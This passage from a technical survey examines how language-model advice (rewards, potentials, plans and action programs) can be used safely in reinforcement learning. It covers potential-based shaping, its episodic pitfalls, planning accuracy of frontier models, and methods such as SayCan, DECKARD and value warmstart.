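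### People make the same mistakes

A person who checks a language model's reward code may overlook reward flooding, because experts often make this error themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to design a reward for a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The learner should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

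Although the task was simple, 53% of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout. The main cause was that they judged each state on its own and forgot that rewards add up. Of all participants, 83% reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned accumulation.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. If the food and water are nine steps apart, the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking looks reasonable. The DoorKey learner walked in circles for the same reason. On a lucky trip, the learner walks nine steps to the food at 0.3 each, eats for about ten steps at 1 each, becomes thirsty and walks back at −1 each. It earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. Standing by the water and drinking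 earns up to 0.3 per step.

Booth and colleagues also found that people overfit rewards, tuning them so closely to one learning method that the rewards work badly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did significantly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

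Larger experiments without participants showed that how well a reward function works can depend heavily on the discount factor and the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings of the reward functions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. With one reward function, the agent avoided hunger for about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 reward functions, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

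In automatic repair, a probe run tests a reward function and a learning algorithm together. Wang and colleagues used only PPO, so their repaired functions may work with PPO but fail with another algorithm. Anyone who changes the algorithm or its settings should probably test the reward function again.

Designing rewards by trial and error makes this kind of overfitting more likely. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight driving projects whose researchers described their design process had used trial and error. Systems like Eureka can overfit too, because they select rewards by how well one training procedure performs with them.

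*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a different check, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between whole patterns of behaviour. It could expose the reward for endless drinking, because a person would prefer the learner that eats, while the reward function gives a higher score to the one that never leaves the water. The paper cautions that the measure can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person really believes.

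## Adding a language model's scores without changing the best policy

Repair and selection both start from a reward function that may train the agent to do the wrong task. Potential-based shaping avoids this risk by adding to the original reward only the discounted change in score, or *potential*, from one state to the next, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Why the scores cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this result. Let Φ(s) be the potential of state s. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus

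F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function of the state that stays within fixed bounds, and γ must be below 1. The proof adds up the extra rewards along the learner's path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. After n steps, all that remains is

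γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. With γ at 0.9 and a potential of 20, the term is about 0.0005 after 100 steps. The extra return is therefore −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner does. Every policy loses the same amount from the same starting state, so their ranking does not change. For the same reason, every action value in a state s drops by Φ(s), so the differences between them stay the same.

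The DoorKey learner that walked in circles would gain nothing under this rule, because each lap returns the score to its starting value. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that lack this form, including a 1998 case in which a simulated bicycle rode in loops to collect extra reward.

A good potential helps the learner find out whether a move was good before reaching the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes the ideal potential as the return that the best policy would earn from each state. When the DoorKey learner faces the key 12 actions from the goal, with γ = 0.9, this potential gives an extra reward of exactly 0 for picking up the key and an immediate −0.06 for turning away.

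The theorem also has a converse, which is that no other form of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. In a particular task, more changes to the reward are harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set.

### A language model as the scorer

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the theorem to a language model's scores. The model receives a subgoal, such as picking up the key, and a short description of the state. It returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how close the learner is to completing the subgoal. The potential is that number times a constant. According to the paper's proposition, the scores can be arbitrarily wrong for any state without changing the best policies.

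The paper checks the proposition on a world with three states in a row. Going forward twice ends the episode and earns 1 on the second step. Staying earns -0.1 and puts the learner back in the first state. Going forward remained the best policy under all four sets of potentials tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the reward of 1.

Other potentials of the same size give a different answer. Set the potential of the last state to −20 and the others to 0, and let the shaping stop when the episode ends:

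| γ = 0.9 | Going forward | Staying forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.9 | −1 |
| Last state at −20 | −15.3 | −1 |
| Last state fixed at 0 | 0.9 | −1 |

Without shaping, going forward is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and staying forever is worth −0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −1. If the last state is scored −20, the reward for the first forward step is unchanged, but the second step gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17. Discounted to the start, that is worth 0.9 × (−17) = −15.3, which is worse than −1, so the learner does better by never finishing.

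The theorem is still correct, but its proof lets n grow without limit, and this episode ends at n = 2. The leftover term is 0.81 × (−20) = −16.2. If the shaping continued after the end, the learner would receive 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2 on every later step, for a discounted total of 16.2, which would exactly cancel the leftover term. Real programs stop at the end of the episode, so the term remains. Fixing the potential of every terminal state at 0 removes it, a solution that later papers credit to Grześ (2017), *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*.

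Hounwanou and colleagues seem to have left this condition out of their check. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a value of 0.71 for going forward, which is 0.9 + 0.81 − 1. With a terminal potential of 0, the value would have been −0.1.

Potentials between 0 and 1 can cause the same problem wherever an episode can end badly. Suppose a learner stands next to lava, and the model gives the lava square a potential of 0.8 because the goal lies just behind it. Stepping into the lava ends the episode and brings 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the goal is 11 steps away and has a potential of 1, walking there brings 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹¹, or about 0.66. Subtracting the starting square's potential lowers both figures equally, so the learner prefers the lava.

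Changing subgoals open another gap. The formula in the paper uses the current subgoal g on both sides:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Suppose the subgoal is the key, and picking it up raises the potential from 0 to 1. The learner receives 0.9. The subgoal then changes to opening the door, for which the learner's potential is 0, so the next step subtracts 0 where it should subtract 1. The learner keeps the 0.9 as a bonus. If it drops the key and the planner asks for the key again, it can collect the bonus again. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term closes the gap:

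F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

This agrees with a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko. They showed that potentials can change during training without changing the best policy, as long as the shaping reward is calculated using the potential each state had when the learner arrived there.

Malformed answers can also stop the terms from cancelling. Hounwanou and colleagues warn that the reward no longer strictly has the potential form if more than about 1% of answers are out of range or unreadable. For example, a program might skip the extra reward whenever it cannot read an answer. If this happens mostly when the learner walks away from the door, the learner gains reward for approaching and seldom loses it for leaving, so it can accumulate reward by going back and forth. The program can avoid this by storing one potential per state, with a default for unreadable answers, and using it both on arrival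 and on departure.

They did not train a learner with these potentials, because their setup would have needed about two calls to the model at every step, or weeks of computing. They switched the shaping off for their DoorKey run. Zhang and colleagues avoided calling the model at every step by having GPT-4o write the progress score as code, which gives a state the same score every time without further calls. Their robot arms solved two long tasks almost every time.

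They also tried using the score itself as the reward, instead of the change in score. Success rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept climbing. This can happen for the same reason that the learner in the earlier example kept circling. With γ at 0.99, a robot that waits at a progress of 0.9 can collect a discounted reward of up to 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 90, so it has little incentive to finish unless the reward for success is very large.

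### A bad potential still costs time

Wiewiora showed in 2003 that Q-learning with a table of estimates and potential-based shaping behaves like unshaped Q-learning that starts with its estimates for each state s higher by Φ(s). Zhang and colleagues reproduce the proof.

A bad potential is therefore a bad first guess, which the learner has to unlearn, as Maclin and Shavlik's network had to unlearn bad rules. If each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, an estimate that starts 20 too high needs about 30 visits to come within 0.9 of the truth. An estimate that starts too low can last much longer, as it could in Maclin and Shavlik's network. Hounwanou and colleagues accept that there is no limit to how much a bad potential can slow learning.

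Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, measured how much language-based bonuses can slow a learner. They used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. A trained classifier compared the learner's recent play with written instructions and gave a bonus when the two matched. The learner also received a standard curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. To find the cause of the slowdown, the researchers then replaced the classifier with exact rules. The learning score below is the number of wins per training episode, averaged over the rooms.

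| Bonus for following instructions | Learning score | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0.069 | 16.7% |
| Exact rules, full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Exact rules, half pay for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exact rules, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Partial matches caused most of the harm. When the order of the instructions no longer mattered, learners went straight to the door named in the last instruction, without the key that opens it. Even perfect bonuses lowered the learning score in that room, from 0.633 to 0.571. The curious learner had found a shortcut there by jumping off a cliff, while the instructions led down a ladder. In an easier room, perfect bonuses raised the score from 0.201 to 0.433.

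Huang and colleagues argue that such bonuses are potential-based in theory, but the ones they used probably were not. Their settings confine the language reward to values between 0 and 1, so the learner never lost any of that reward by undoing its progress, and nothing cancelled the bonuses it had already received. The study is strong evidence against rewarding loose matches, but weaker evidence about true potentials.

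### Potentials learned from pictures

A more direct test comes from Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, supplies the advice for a simulated robot arm:

1. The robot explores without guidance, and the program stores images of what happens.
2. The program picks random pairs of images and asks the model which one is closer to a goal described in a sentence.
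3. A small network learns a score for each image from these answers, using the same preference formula as the NetHack agents of Klissarov and colleagues.
4. The program squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses it as the potential, with terminal states fixed at 0.
5. The robot trains on the task reward plus the change in potential, and the cycle repeats with new images.

The limit of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Because the terminal potential is 0, a potential above 1 could make the shaped reward for the final, successful step negative. The theorem would still hold, but the learner would find it harder to discover that reaching the goal is worthwhile.

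Because wrong answers can't change the best policy, the researchers chose small models that run on a single graphics processor. The models' answers were poor, and one model preferred the second image in at least 80% of comparisons on every task, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Always choosing the same position would have been right 49.5% of the time. The table shows how often the models were right, and the results over five runs when either the change in the score or the score itself was added to the learner's task reward.

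| Task | Correct answers | Change in score | Score itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster than no advice | About as good |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster than no advice | Interfered with learning |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster than no advice | Interfered with learning |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster than no advice | Interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster than no advice | About as good |

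On the button task, the learned potential beat a reward that people had written with access to exact positions. It helped slightly on two other tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, where the model was right only 47.7% and 48.5% of the time.

Müller and Kudenko also tested bad advice on the door task by replacing the model with exact measurements and flipping a chosen share of the answers. When 60% of the answers were correct, learning was clearly faster than without advice. When every answer was wrong, learners started more slowly than unaided ones because the potential drew them away from the door. They still learned the task, and over 20 runs they ended up ahead of the unaided learners.

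That last result is odd, and the researchers can only suggest that the backwards potential made exploration more varied. The unaided learners were also easy to beat, since many never reached the goal by chance and so had nothing to learn from. A backwards potential might do more harm on a task that unaided learners can already solve.

### Hints that do not fit the form

Much useful advice is not a score for a state. Wang and colleagues point out that their model-written rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, since they include terms such as penalties for going too long without progress. Even a one-off bonus for a milestone can change which route is best. In the potential form, the learner receives the bonus but later has to give it back. If every state in which the learner holds the key has a potential of 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the learner receives 0.495 for picking up the key.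 It then loses 0.005 for each step it holds the key and 0.5 when the episode ends.

Potential-based shaping also does not suit preferences about how a robot should move. A designer who asks for smooth motion wants to change which policy is best, and this kind of shaping is designed to prevent that.

Advice about actions is harder to include without changing the best policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues, who first tried to include it, proposed in 2015 that a learner could turn any advice into a potential by learning the potential during training. The potential then depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping lowers each action value by a different amount, and the learner must add that amount back when it chooses an action. They mistakenly added back the potential's initial value, which was zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues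 showed that the learner must add back the current value instead.

The flaw appeared in a test on a grid of four squares, where the advice rewarded every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration, but the corrected version did. With good advice, however, the corrected version learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Because the potential kept changing, the amount that the learner added back no longer matched the amount that had shaped its earlier rewards, and this mismatch discouraged the moves that the advice recommended.

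Behboudian and colleagues therefore gave up shaping the reward. Their method, PIES, learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

task value + ξ × advice value

The weight ξ falls in equal steps from 1 to 0, after which the advice has no influence. PIES found the best policy on the small grid even with the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unaided learner, slightly on the small grid and more clearly on a 20×20 grid and a pole-balancing task.

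These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers set the speed of fading to suit the quality of the advice. On the small grid, they faded out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to use the same speed either way.

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up the guarantee in *World Potential Model*. They train language models to act in two text-based worlds, one of household tasks and one of science experiments. A separate, unmodified model judges which milestone the agent has reached. The milestone determines the potential, and the change in potential becomes extra reward. When they add up these rewards, they multiply γ by a further factor ρ between 0 and 1, so the potentials of intermediate states no longer cancel as they would with ρ at 1. They do this to distinguish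 between two failed attempts when one got much further than the other.

The judgments were fairly accurate. Seven models picked the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of the time on average, and placed a situation at the right milestone 74.7% of the time. In all six combinations of agent and world, agents trained with the judgments succeeded more often than agents rewarded only for the outcome, by 5.08 points on average over three seeds. This shows that the judgments helped, but testing whether dropping the guarantee also helped would require a comparison with ρ at 1. The judge also relied on milestones taken from one successful expert attempt at each task, which is not available for many tasks.

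### Guarantee or selection

Hounwanou and colleagues criticise Eureka and Text2Reward because a faulty reward function from either system can change which policy is best. They think anyone who departs from the potential form should say why.

Eureka selects reward functions by fitness, which normally rejects those that teach the wrong task. Selection also catches a failure that the theorem allows, in which a potential leaves the best policy unchanged but the agent uses up its whole training budget before learning that policy well. The agent then has low fitness, so the search discards the potential.

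But selection tests reward functions only at the amount of training that the search used. When Zhang and colleagues used raw progress as the reward, success rose and then fell. A search that measured fitness near the peak would have kept that reward function, and longer training would then have produced a robot that succeeded less often. When the reward is the change in progress, longer training does not create an incentive to abandon the task.

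The criticism is fairer to Text2Reward, which has neither protection unless a person judges the trained robot.

Neither protection helps if the measure of success is wrong. A potential would have preserved the NetHack agents' hallucinated-oracle strategy like any other high-scoring policy, and selection by the same test would have favoured it.

The potential form works when the learner receives a sound task reward during training and the advice can be written as a score for states. It needs no extra training runs, so it is the natural choice for a physical robot. Selection can be used when training is practical to repeat and someone can measure how well a finished policy performs, even if success is too rare to serve as a reward. It also allows advice about smoothness or style, provided the fitness function takes them into account. When both sets of conditions hold, a language model could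 write several potentials as code, and a search could keep the one whose learner performs best. A poor potential would then waste one training run, and the chosen potential would remain safe to use for longer training.

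## Using plans and action suggestions that may be wrong

A plan influences a learner more directly than rewards or potentials do, because it determines what the learner attempts next rather than the reward it receives. If the learner must follow a plan that is missing a step, it may be unable to reach the goal. The amount of protection a learner needs therefore depends on how often language models get plans wrong.

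### How good the plans are

Hounwanou and colleagues audited a small model's plans separately from any training. They asked the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 for plans for 20 MiniGrid tasks and compared the answers with hand-written lists of steps. Their program could read every plan, but on average the plans covered only 54.8% of the listed steps and added 5.3 steps that matched nothing on the list. The plans averaged eight steps, compared with about 3.6 for the hand-written lists.

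The grading depended partly on wording. A listed step counted as covered if at least half of its content words of three or more letters appeared in one of the model's steps. In "go to the goal", only "goal" counts, so this rule would reject the correct step "walk to the green square" and accept "move away from the goal". The 54.8% figure therefore reflects both planning errors and differences in vocabulary, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

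In a pilot on the 6×6 version of DoorKey, the wording of the plans was enough to make them useless. A program gave the learner one step of the plan at a time and moved on when an event in the game matched a phrase such as "unlock the door". Steps like "Move down to reach the wall" matched no event, so in three runs the program never reached a second step and the learner kept receiving the same useless instruction. The learner succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for a learner without a plan. This doesn't show that the plans did harm, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and 30,000 training steps are far too few for this task. Better planning would not fix the wording problem, since a perfect plan would also have stalled if its phrases matched no event.

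The strongest recent models plan much better than this, at least when they have the rules. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models complete formal descriptions of 360 new tasks, such as stacking blocks and transporting packages, and checked every plan by machine. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best of three conventional planning programs solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. Gemini was not relying only on familiar words, because it still solved 231 tasks when the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, whereas GPT-3.5 had solved none.

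Models score lower when they have to interpret a scene and act in it. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let ten models choose actions in 157 household, navigation and science tasks. OpenAI's Astra completed 80.3%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 70.1% and Anthropic's Fable 63.7%. Three models with freely downloadable weights completed 19.1% to 31.2%. For *MindTopo*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) built puzzles such as connecting pipes and untangling ropes. GPT-6 Astra completed 49.8% of them, and all 13 models did worse at planning than at answering questions about similar scenes.

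Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged a 77.8% success rate as a planner on 16 robot tasks, while people averaged 90.5%. Astra matched or beat people on five of the tasks but succeeded 28% of the time on another. A correction specific to that task raised its success rate there to 100%.

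A learner also needs to know when a goal is impossible. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten impossible tasks among its 50, and the models recognised them in fewer than 10% of episodes. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a whole plan in advance, but no set-up solved more than 40% by acting step by step. An agent acting step by step could have written the same plan first and then carried it out, so the environment does not explain the gap. Most agents acted without checking the current state, and one illegal action ended the episode. These were older models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and newer ones may well do better.

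### Weighing a plan by the chance of success

Astra completed 80.3% of the planning tasks in the study by Huang and colleagues but only 41.8% of those in which it had to control a robot's movements. Knowing the next step is clearly different from being able to carry it out. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built a system called SayCan that takes both into account. Their kitchen robot had already learned skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the apple". To choose the next skill, SayCan calculates

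chance that the skill is the right next step × chance that the skill succeeds from here

The first number is the probability that a language model would produce a given skill's name as the next line of the plan. SayCan scores only the names of skills the robot has, instead of letting the model write freely, so it avoids the vocabulary problem in the DoorKey pilot.

The second number comes from reinforcement learning. A skill gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no discounting. If it succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, so its learned value estimates its chance of success.

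Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. The language model gives 0.6 to "pick up the sponge" and 0.3 to "find a sponge". The robot's chance of picking up a sponge it cannot see is 0.1, and its chance of finding one is 0.8. The products are

- pick up the sponge: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
- find a sponge: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

The robot looks for a sponge, although the language model assigned a higher probability to the other skill. SayCan then adds the chosen skill to the plan and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

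Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Human raters judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil each instruction.

| Kind of instruction | Number | With the chance of success | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% | 73% |
| Spelled out in detail | 15 | 93% | 93% |
| Dependent on the robot's situation | 11 | 64% | 18% |
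| Many steps | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| All kinds, including three not shown | 101 | 84% | 67% |

The extra factor helped most when the right next step depended on the situation, for example when the robot might already be holding the can it had to put down. There were only 11 such instructions, and the factor raised the number of correct plans from two to seven. It made no difference when the instruction already spelled out what to do. A skill can fail even when it is the right choice, and the robot itself completed 74% of the instructions.

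The chance of success filters out actions that the robot cannot perform, but not actions that are unhelpful. SayCan had trouble with requests like "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". If an apple is within reach, the robot can easily pick it up, so the high chance of success may even make the mistake more likely. On long instructions, most failures occurred because the language model ended the plan too early. Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of all errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates.

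SayCan also depends on skills that the robot has learned beforehand. A new DoorKey learner estimates a value of zero for everything, so a suggestion weighted 0.6 and one weighted 0.3 both score zero. If the learner kept learning while using this rule, it would rarely retry a skill it had wrongly rated near zero, as with bad advice in Maclin and Shavlik's network. A learner that is still improving needs another way to decide whether to accept a given suggestion.

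### Treating the plan as a hypothesis

An untrained agent can instead start with the language model's plan and correct it from experience. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) tests this approach with a Minecraft agent called DECKARD. Before the agent was trained, Codex listed the ingredients and tools needed for 391 items. Only 55% of the recipes were exactly right, including quantities, but 69% were right for the 37 items needed to make tools.

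The recipes form a diagram with arrows from each requirement to the items that need it. DECKARD uses it as follows:

1. It lists the items that it has never obtained but that the diagram links to items it has. If it is working towards a goal, it keeps only those on the predicted route.
2. It picks one, gathers what it can with the skills it has already learned, and explores.
3. If it obtains a new item, it marks the item as verified, corrects the diagram and starts training a skill for obtaining that item again.
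4. If it has tried everything on the list a set number of times without finding anything new, it also explores from other verified items, whether or not the diagram recommends them.

An agent that has just made planks could next try to make a door or a stick. If its goal is a wooden pickaxe, the diagram leads to the stick, so the agent ignores the door.

Step 4 lets the agent find the right route even when the plan is wrong. As in the work of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the advice determines what the learner explores first, but the learner can still explore the rest. This also makes omissions easier to detect than they were for Du and colleagues. If DECKARD's diagram lacked the wood pickaxe, the agent would repeatedly fail to mine stone, which would lead it to search more widely. Codex made a comparable mistake when it classed glass as something a player can simply collect, but the agent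 still found the correct recipe.

DECKARD learned to make a stone pickaxe after 2.6 million steps, compared with 32 million for the same agent without the predicted recipes. It was faster mostly because it trained only the few skills it needed, such as collecting logs, while the agent without recipes trained skills for about 15 kinds of collectable item on the way to the pickaxe. Once trained, both versions succeeded equally often. Both started with a network trained on videos of people playing Minecraft.

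Nottingham and colleagues also tested DECKARD with bad advice. They took a perfect diagram and inserted or deleted a chosen share of the arrows, using at least three seeds for each kind and rate of error. Even with large errors, DECKARD made the stone pickaxe sooner than the agent without a diagram. It handled both missing and false requirements, while the repair method of Efthymiadis and colleagues handled only things that did not exist.

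However, the false requirements were fairly mild. Each one added sand to a recipe, and the agent can learn to collect sand, though it is rarer than wood. A false requirement for diamonds would have made the agent look for something far harder to obtain than the pickaxe. The method also assumes that a recipe always works the same way, so that a single success can verify it.

### Sending the plan to a checker

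Testing a plan by experience takes many steps, and on a physical robot some of those steps could do damage. If someone can write down the rules of the task, a program can check the plan before the learner acts on it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose a loop of this kind:

1. A language model writes a candidate plan.
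2. Separate programs, called critics, examine it. Some check correctness, for example whether each action is possible when its turn comes. Others judge style, and these may be language models.
3. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
4. The loop ends when every critic of correctness accepts the plan.

Without feedback, GPT-4 solved about a third of problems in Blocks World, a block-stacking task, in the tests that the paper reports. With a standard plan validator as critic, success rose to 82% within 15 rounds. In a version of the task with misleading names, the loop reached only about 10%. However many bad plans the validator rejects, the language model still has to produce a good one.

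The first half of the paper's title is out of date. It rested on results such as GPT-4 writing a workable plan only about 12% of the time, and Corrêa and colleagues have since measured far better planning. The case for a checker holds up better, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of their 360 tasks and a learner cannot tell from the text which plans are bad. The model is not a safe substitute for the checker. When Kambhampati and colleagues had GPT-4 criticise its own answers to a puzzle similar to map colouring, its performance got worse because it rejected some correct answers. In 2026, Huang and colleagues found that self-review could still turn right judgments into wrong ones.

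A plan that passes the checker can still fail if the checker's rules are wrong or incomplete. If the formal description of DoorKey omits that the door is locked, the checker will accept a plan that leaves out the key. Writing the rules also takes work, and once they exist, a conventional planner may find a plan by itself with much less computation. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this, but argue that language models can propose plans for many problems that conventional planners cannot represent.

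Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the loop to a learner's reward. A language model proposed one action at a time, and a checker rejected any action that was impossible in the current state and asked again. The finished plan then supplied the potential for reward shaping. For plans made of larger steps, such as "pick up the key", the potential was the number of those steps the learner had completed. (Their general formula for this case leaves out the discount factor, without which the extra rewards do not cancel exactly unless γ is 1.)

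Checking plans for legality helped on some tasks and hurt on another. When plans were made of single moves, the models rarely reached the goal unaided. With the checker they often did on two simple grids, but on DoorKey only GPT-3.5 succeeded. The other models repeated legal but useless moves until they ran out of queries. On a larger key-and-door task, where plans were made of bigger steps, results were worse with the checker. Claude Haiku reached all the subgoals when it wrote the whole plan at once, but only 47% of them when it proposed one step at a time with the checker. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that some models plan better when asked for the whole plan at once. Checking a complete plan and returning all the errors, as the 2024 proposal allows, would avoid this problem.

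Complete plans clearly helped the learners, whether they listed subgoals or single moves. Among the small grids, the gain was largest on the 5×5 DoorKey. Incomplete plans helped only if they consisted of subgoals, and even one correct subgoal out of four or five made Q-learning faster. One likely reason is that a reward for having the key is useful wherever the learner finds it, while a list of moves is useful only in the exact states it passes through. This favours asking an unreliable advisor for subgoals and leaving the individual moves to the learner.

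### Breaking a good plan one skill at a time

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) damaged parts of a plan to measure which ones matter most. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote an *advice program*, a set of rules that selects an action in every situation. The main task was UnlockPickup, in which the learner fetches a key, unlocks a door, puts the key down and picks up a box in the next room.

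The undamaged program solves the task with eight skills. Kadkol and Wong replaced five of them (finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, opening it and finding the box) with random actions, first one at a time and then in all ten pairs. The learner was a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. Each result is an average over five seeds.

During training, the learner takes a random action with probability ε/2, the program's action with probability ε/2, and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Over the first fifth of training, ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05, so the program's share of steps fades from 25% to 2.5% but never reaches zero.

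The learner also gets a head start from recordings of the program. Kadkol and Wong compared two ways of providing it. The simpler one keeps only the successful episodes and trains the learner's action values on the actions in them, so the learner tends to copy the program at the start of training, including its mistakes.

The other method, *value warmstart*, passes on which situations are promising but not which actions to take:

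1. Record 200 episodes of the program, including failures.
2. Train a network to imitate the program from the learner's limited view, since the program can use information about the whole grid.
3. Run the imitator for another 200 episodes and calculate the discounted return that followed each moment.
4. Train a second network to predict this return from the learner's view. Call the prediction V.
5. Start the learner with the value of every action set to V.

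Suppose, for example, that the box is straight ahead, but a clumsy program turns left and reaches it by a detour. A learner that copies the program starts with a value of, say, 0.6 for turning left. The recordings never show the program going forward from this position, so the network's value for that action is arbitrary, perhaps 0. The learner therefore turns left and will discover the shortcut only if it explores.

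With value warmstart, all actions start at 0.6. Going forward leads to a square next to the box. The imitator passed through that square shortly before succeeding, so V there might be 0.8. With γ at 0.99, the first attempt gives a target of 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79, so the estimated value of going forward rises. Turning left leads to a situation worth perhaps 0.59, which gives a target of 0.58, so the estimated value of turning left falls slightly. The learner can start to correct the program after trying each action once. By Wiewiora's result, starting a table of estimates this way would be equivalent to potential-based shaping with V as the potential, though the equivalence is not exact for a neural network.

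With copying, the learners mostly started with high returns, but these dropped almost to zero between 500,000 and a million steps. By two million steps, returns had recovered only to between about 0.4 and 0.7 when one skill was random. Kadkol and Wong explain that new experience overwrote the copied behaviour before the learner had found anything to replace the broken skill. The untested actions probably made this worse, because their values are not based on data but can still enter Q-learning's targets and distort the values that supported the copied behaviour.

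Learners with value warmstart had no copied behaviour to lose. They started near zero and rose without a collapse. The table gives Kadkol and Wong's results for single broken skills.

| Skill replaced by random actions | Return of the program alone | Return of the learner with value warmstart |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
| Picking up the key | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
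| Going to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | About 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

An unaided learner stayed near zero throughout. In the last two rows, the advised learner ended up far better than its advisor, so it had done more than copy the advice.

Random actions at the door do little damage because the rest of the program compensates. If a random turn leaves the learner facing away from the door, the rule for going to the door brings it back for another try. The program can't compensate in this way for random actions when finding the box, since a random walk around the second room may use up the episode. With two skills broken, most learners still reached a high return by 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest, with random actions for finding both the door and the box, levelled off at a return of about 0.6.

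Copying might still be better for a very short training run, because learners that copy start with high performance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of copying, since value warmstart differs in other ways, such as learning from failed episodes.

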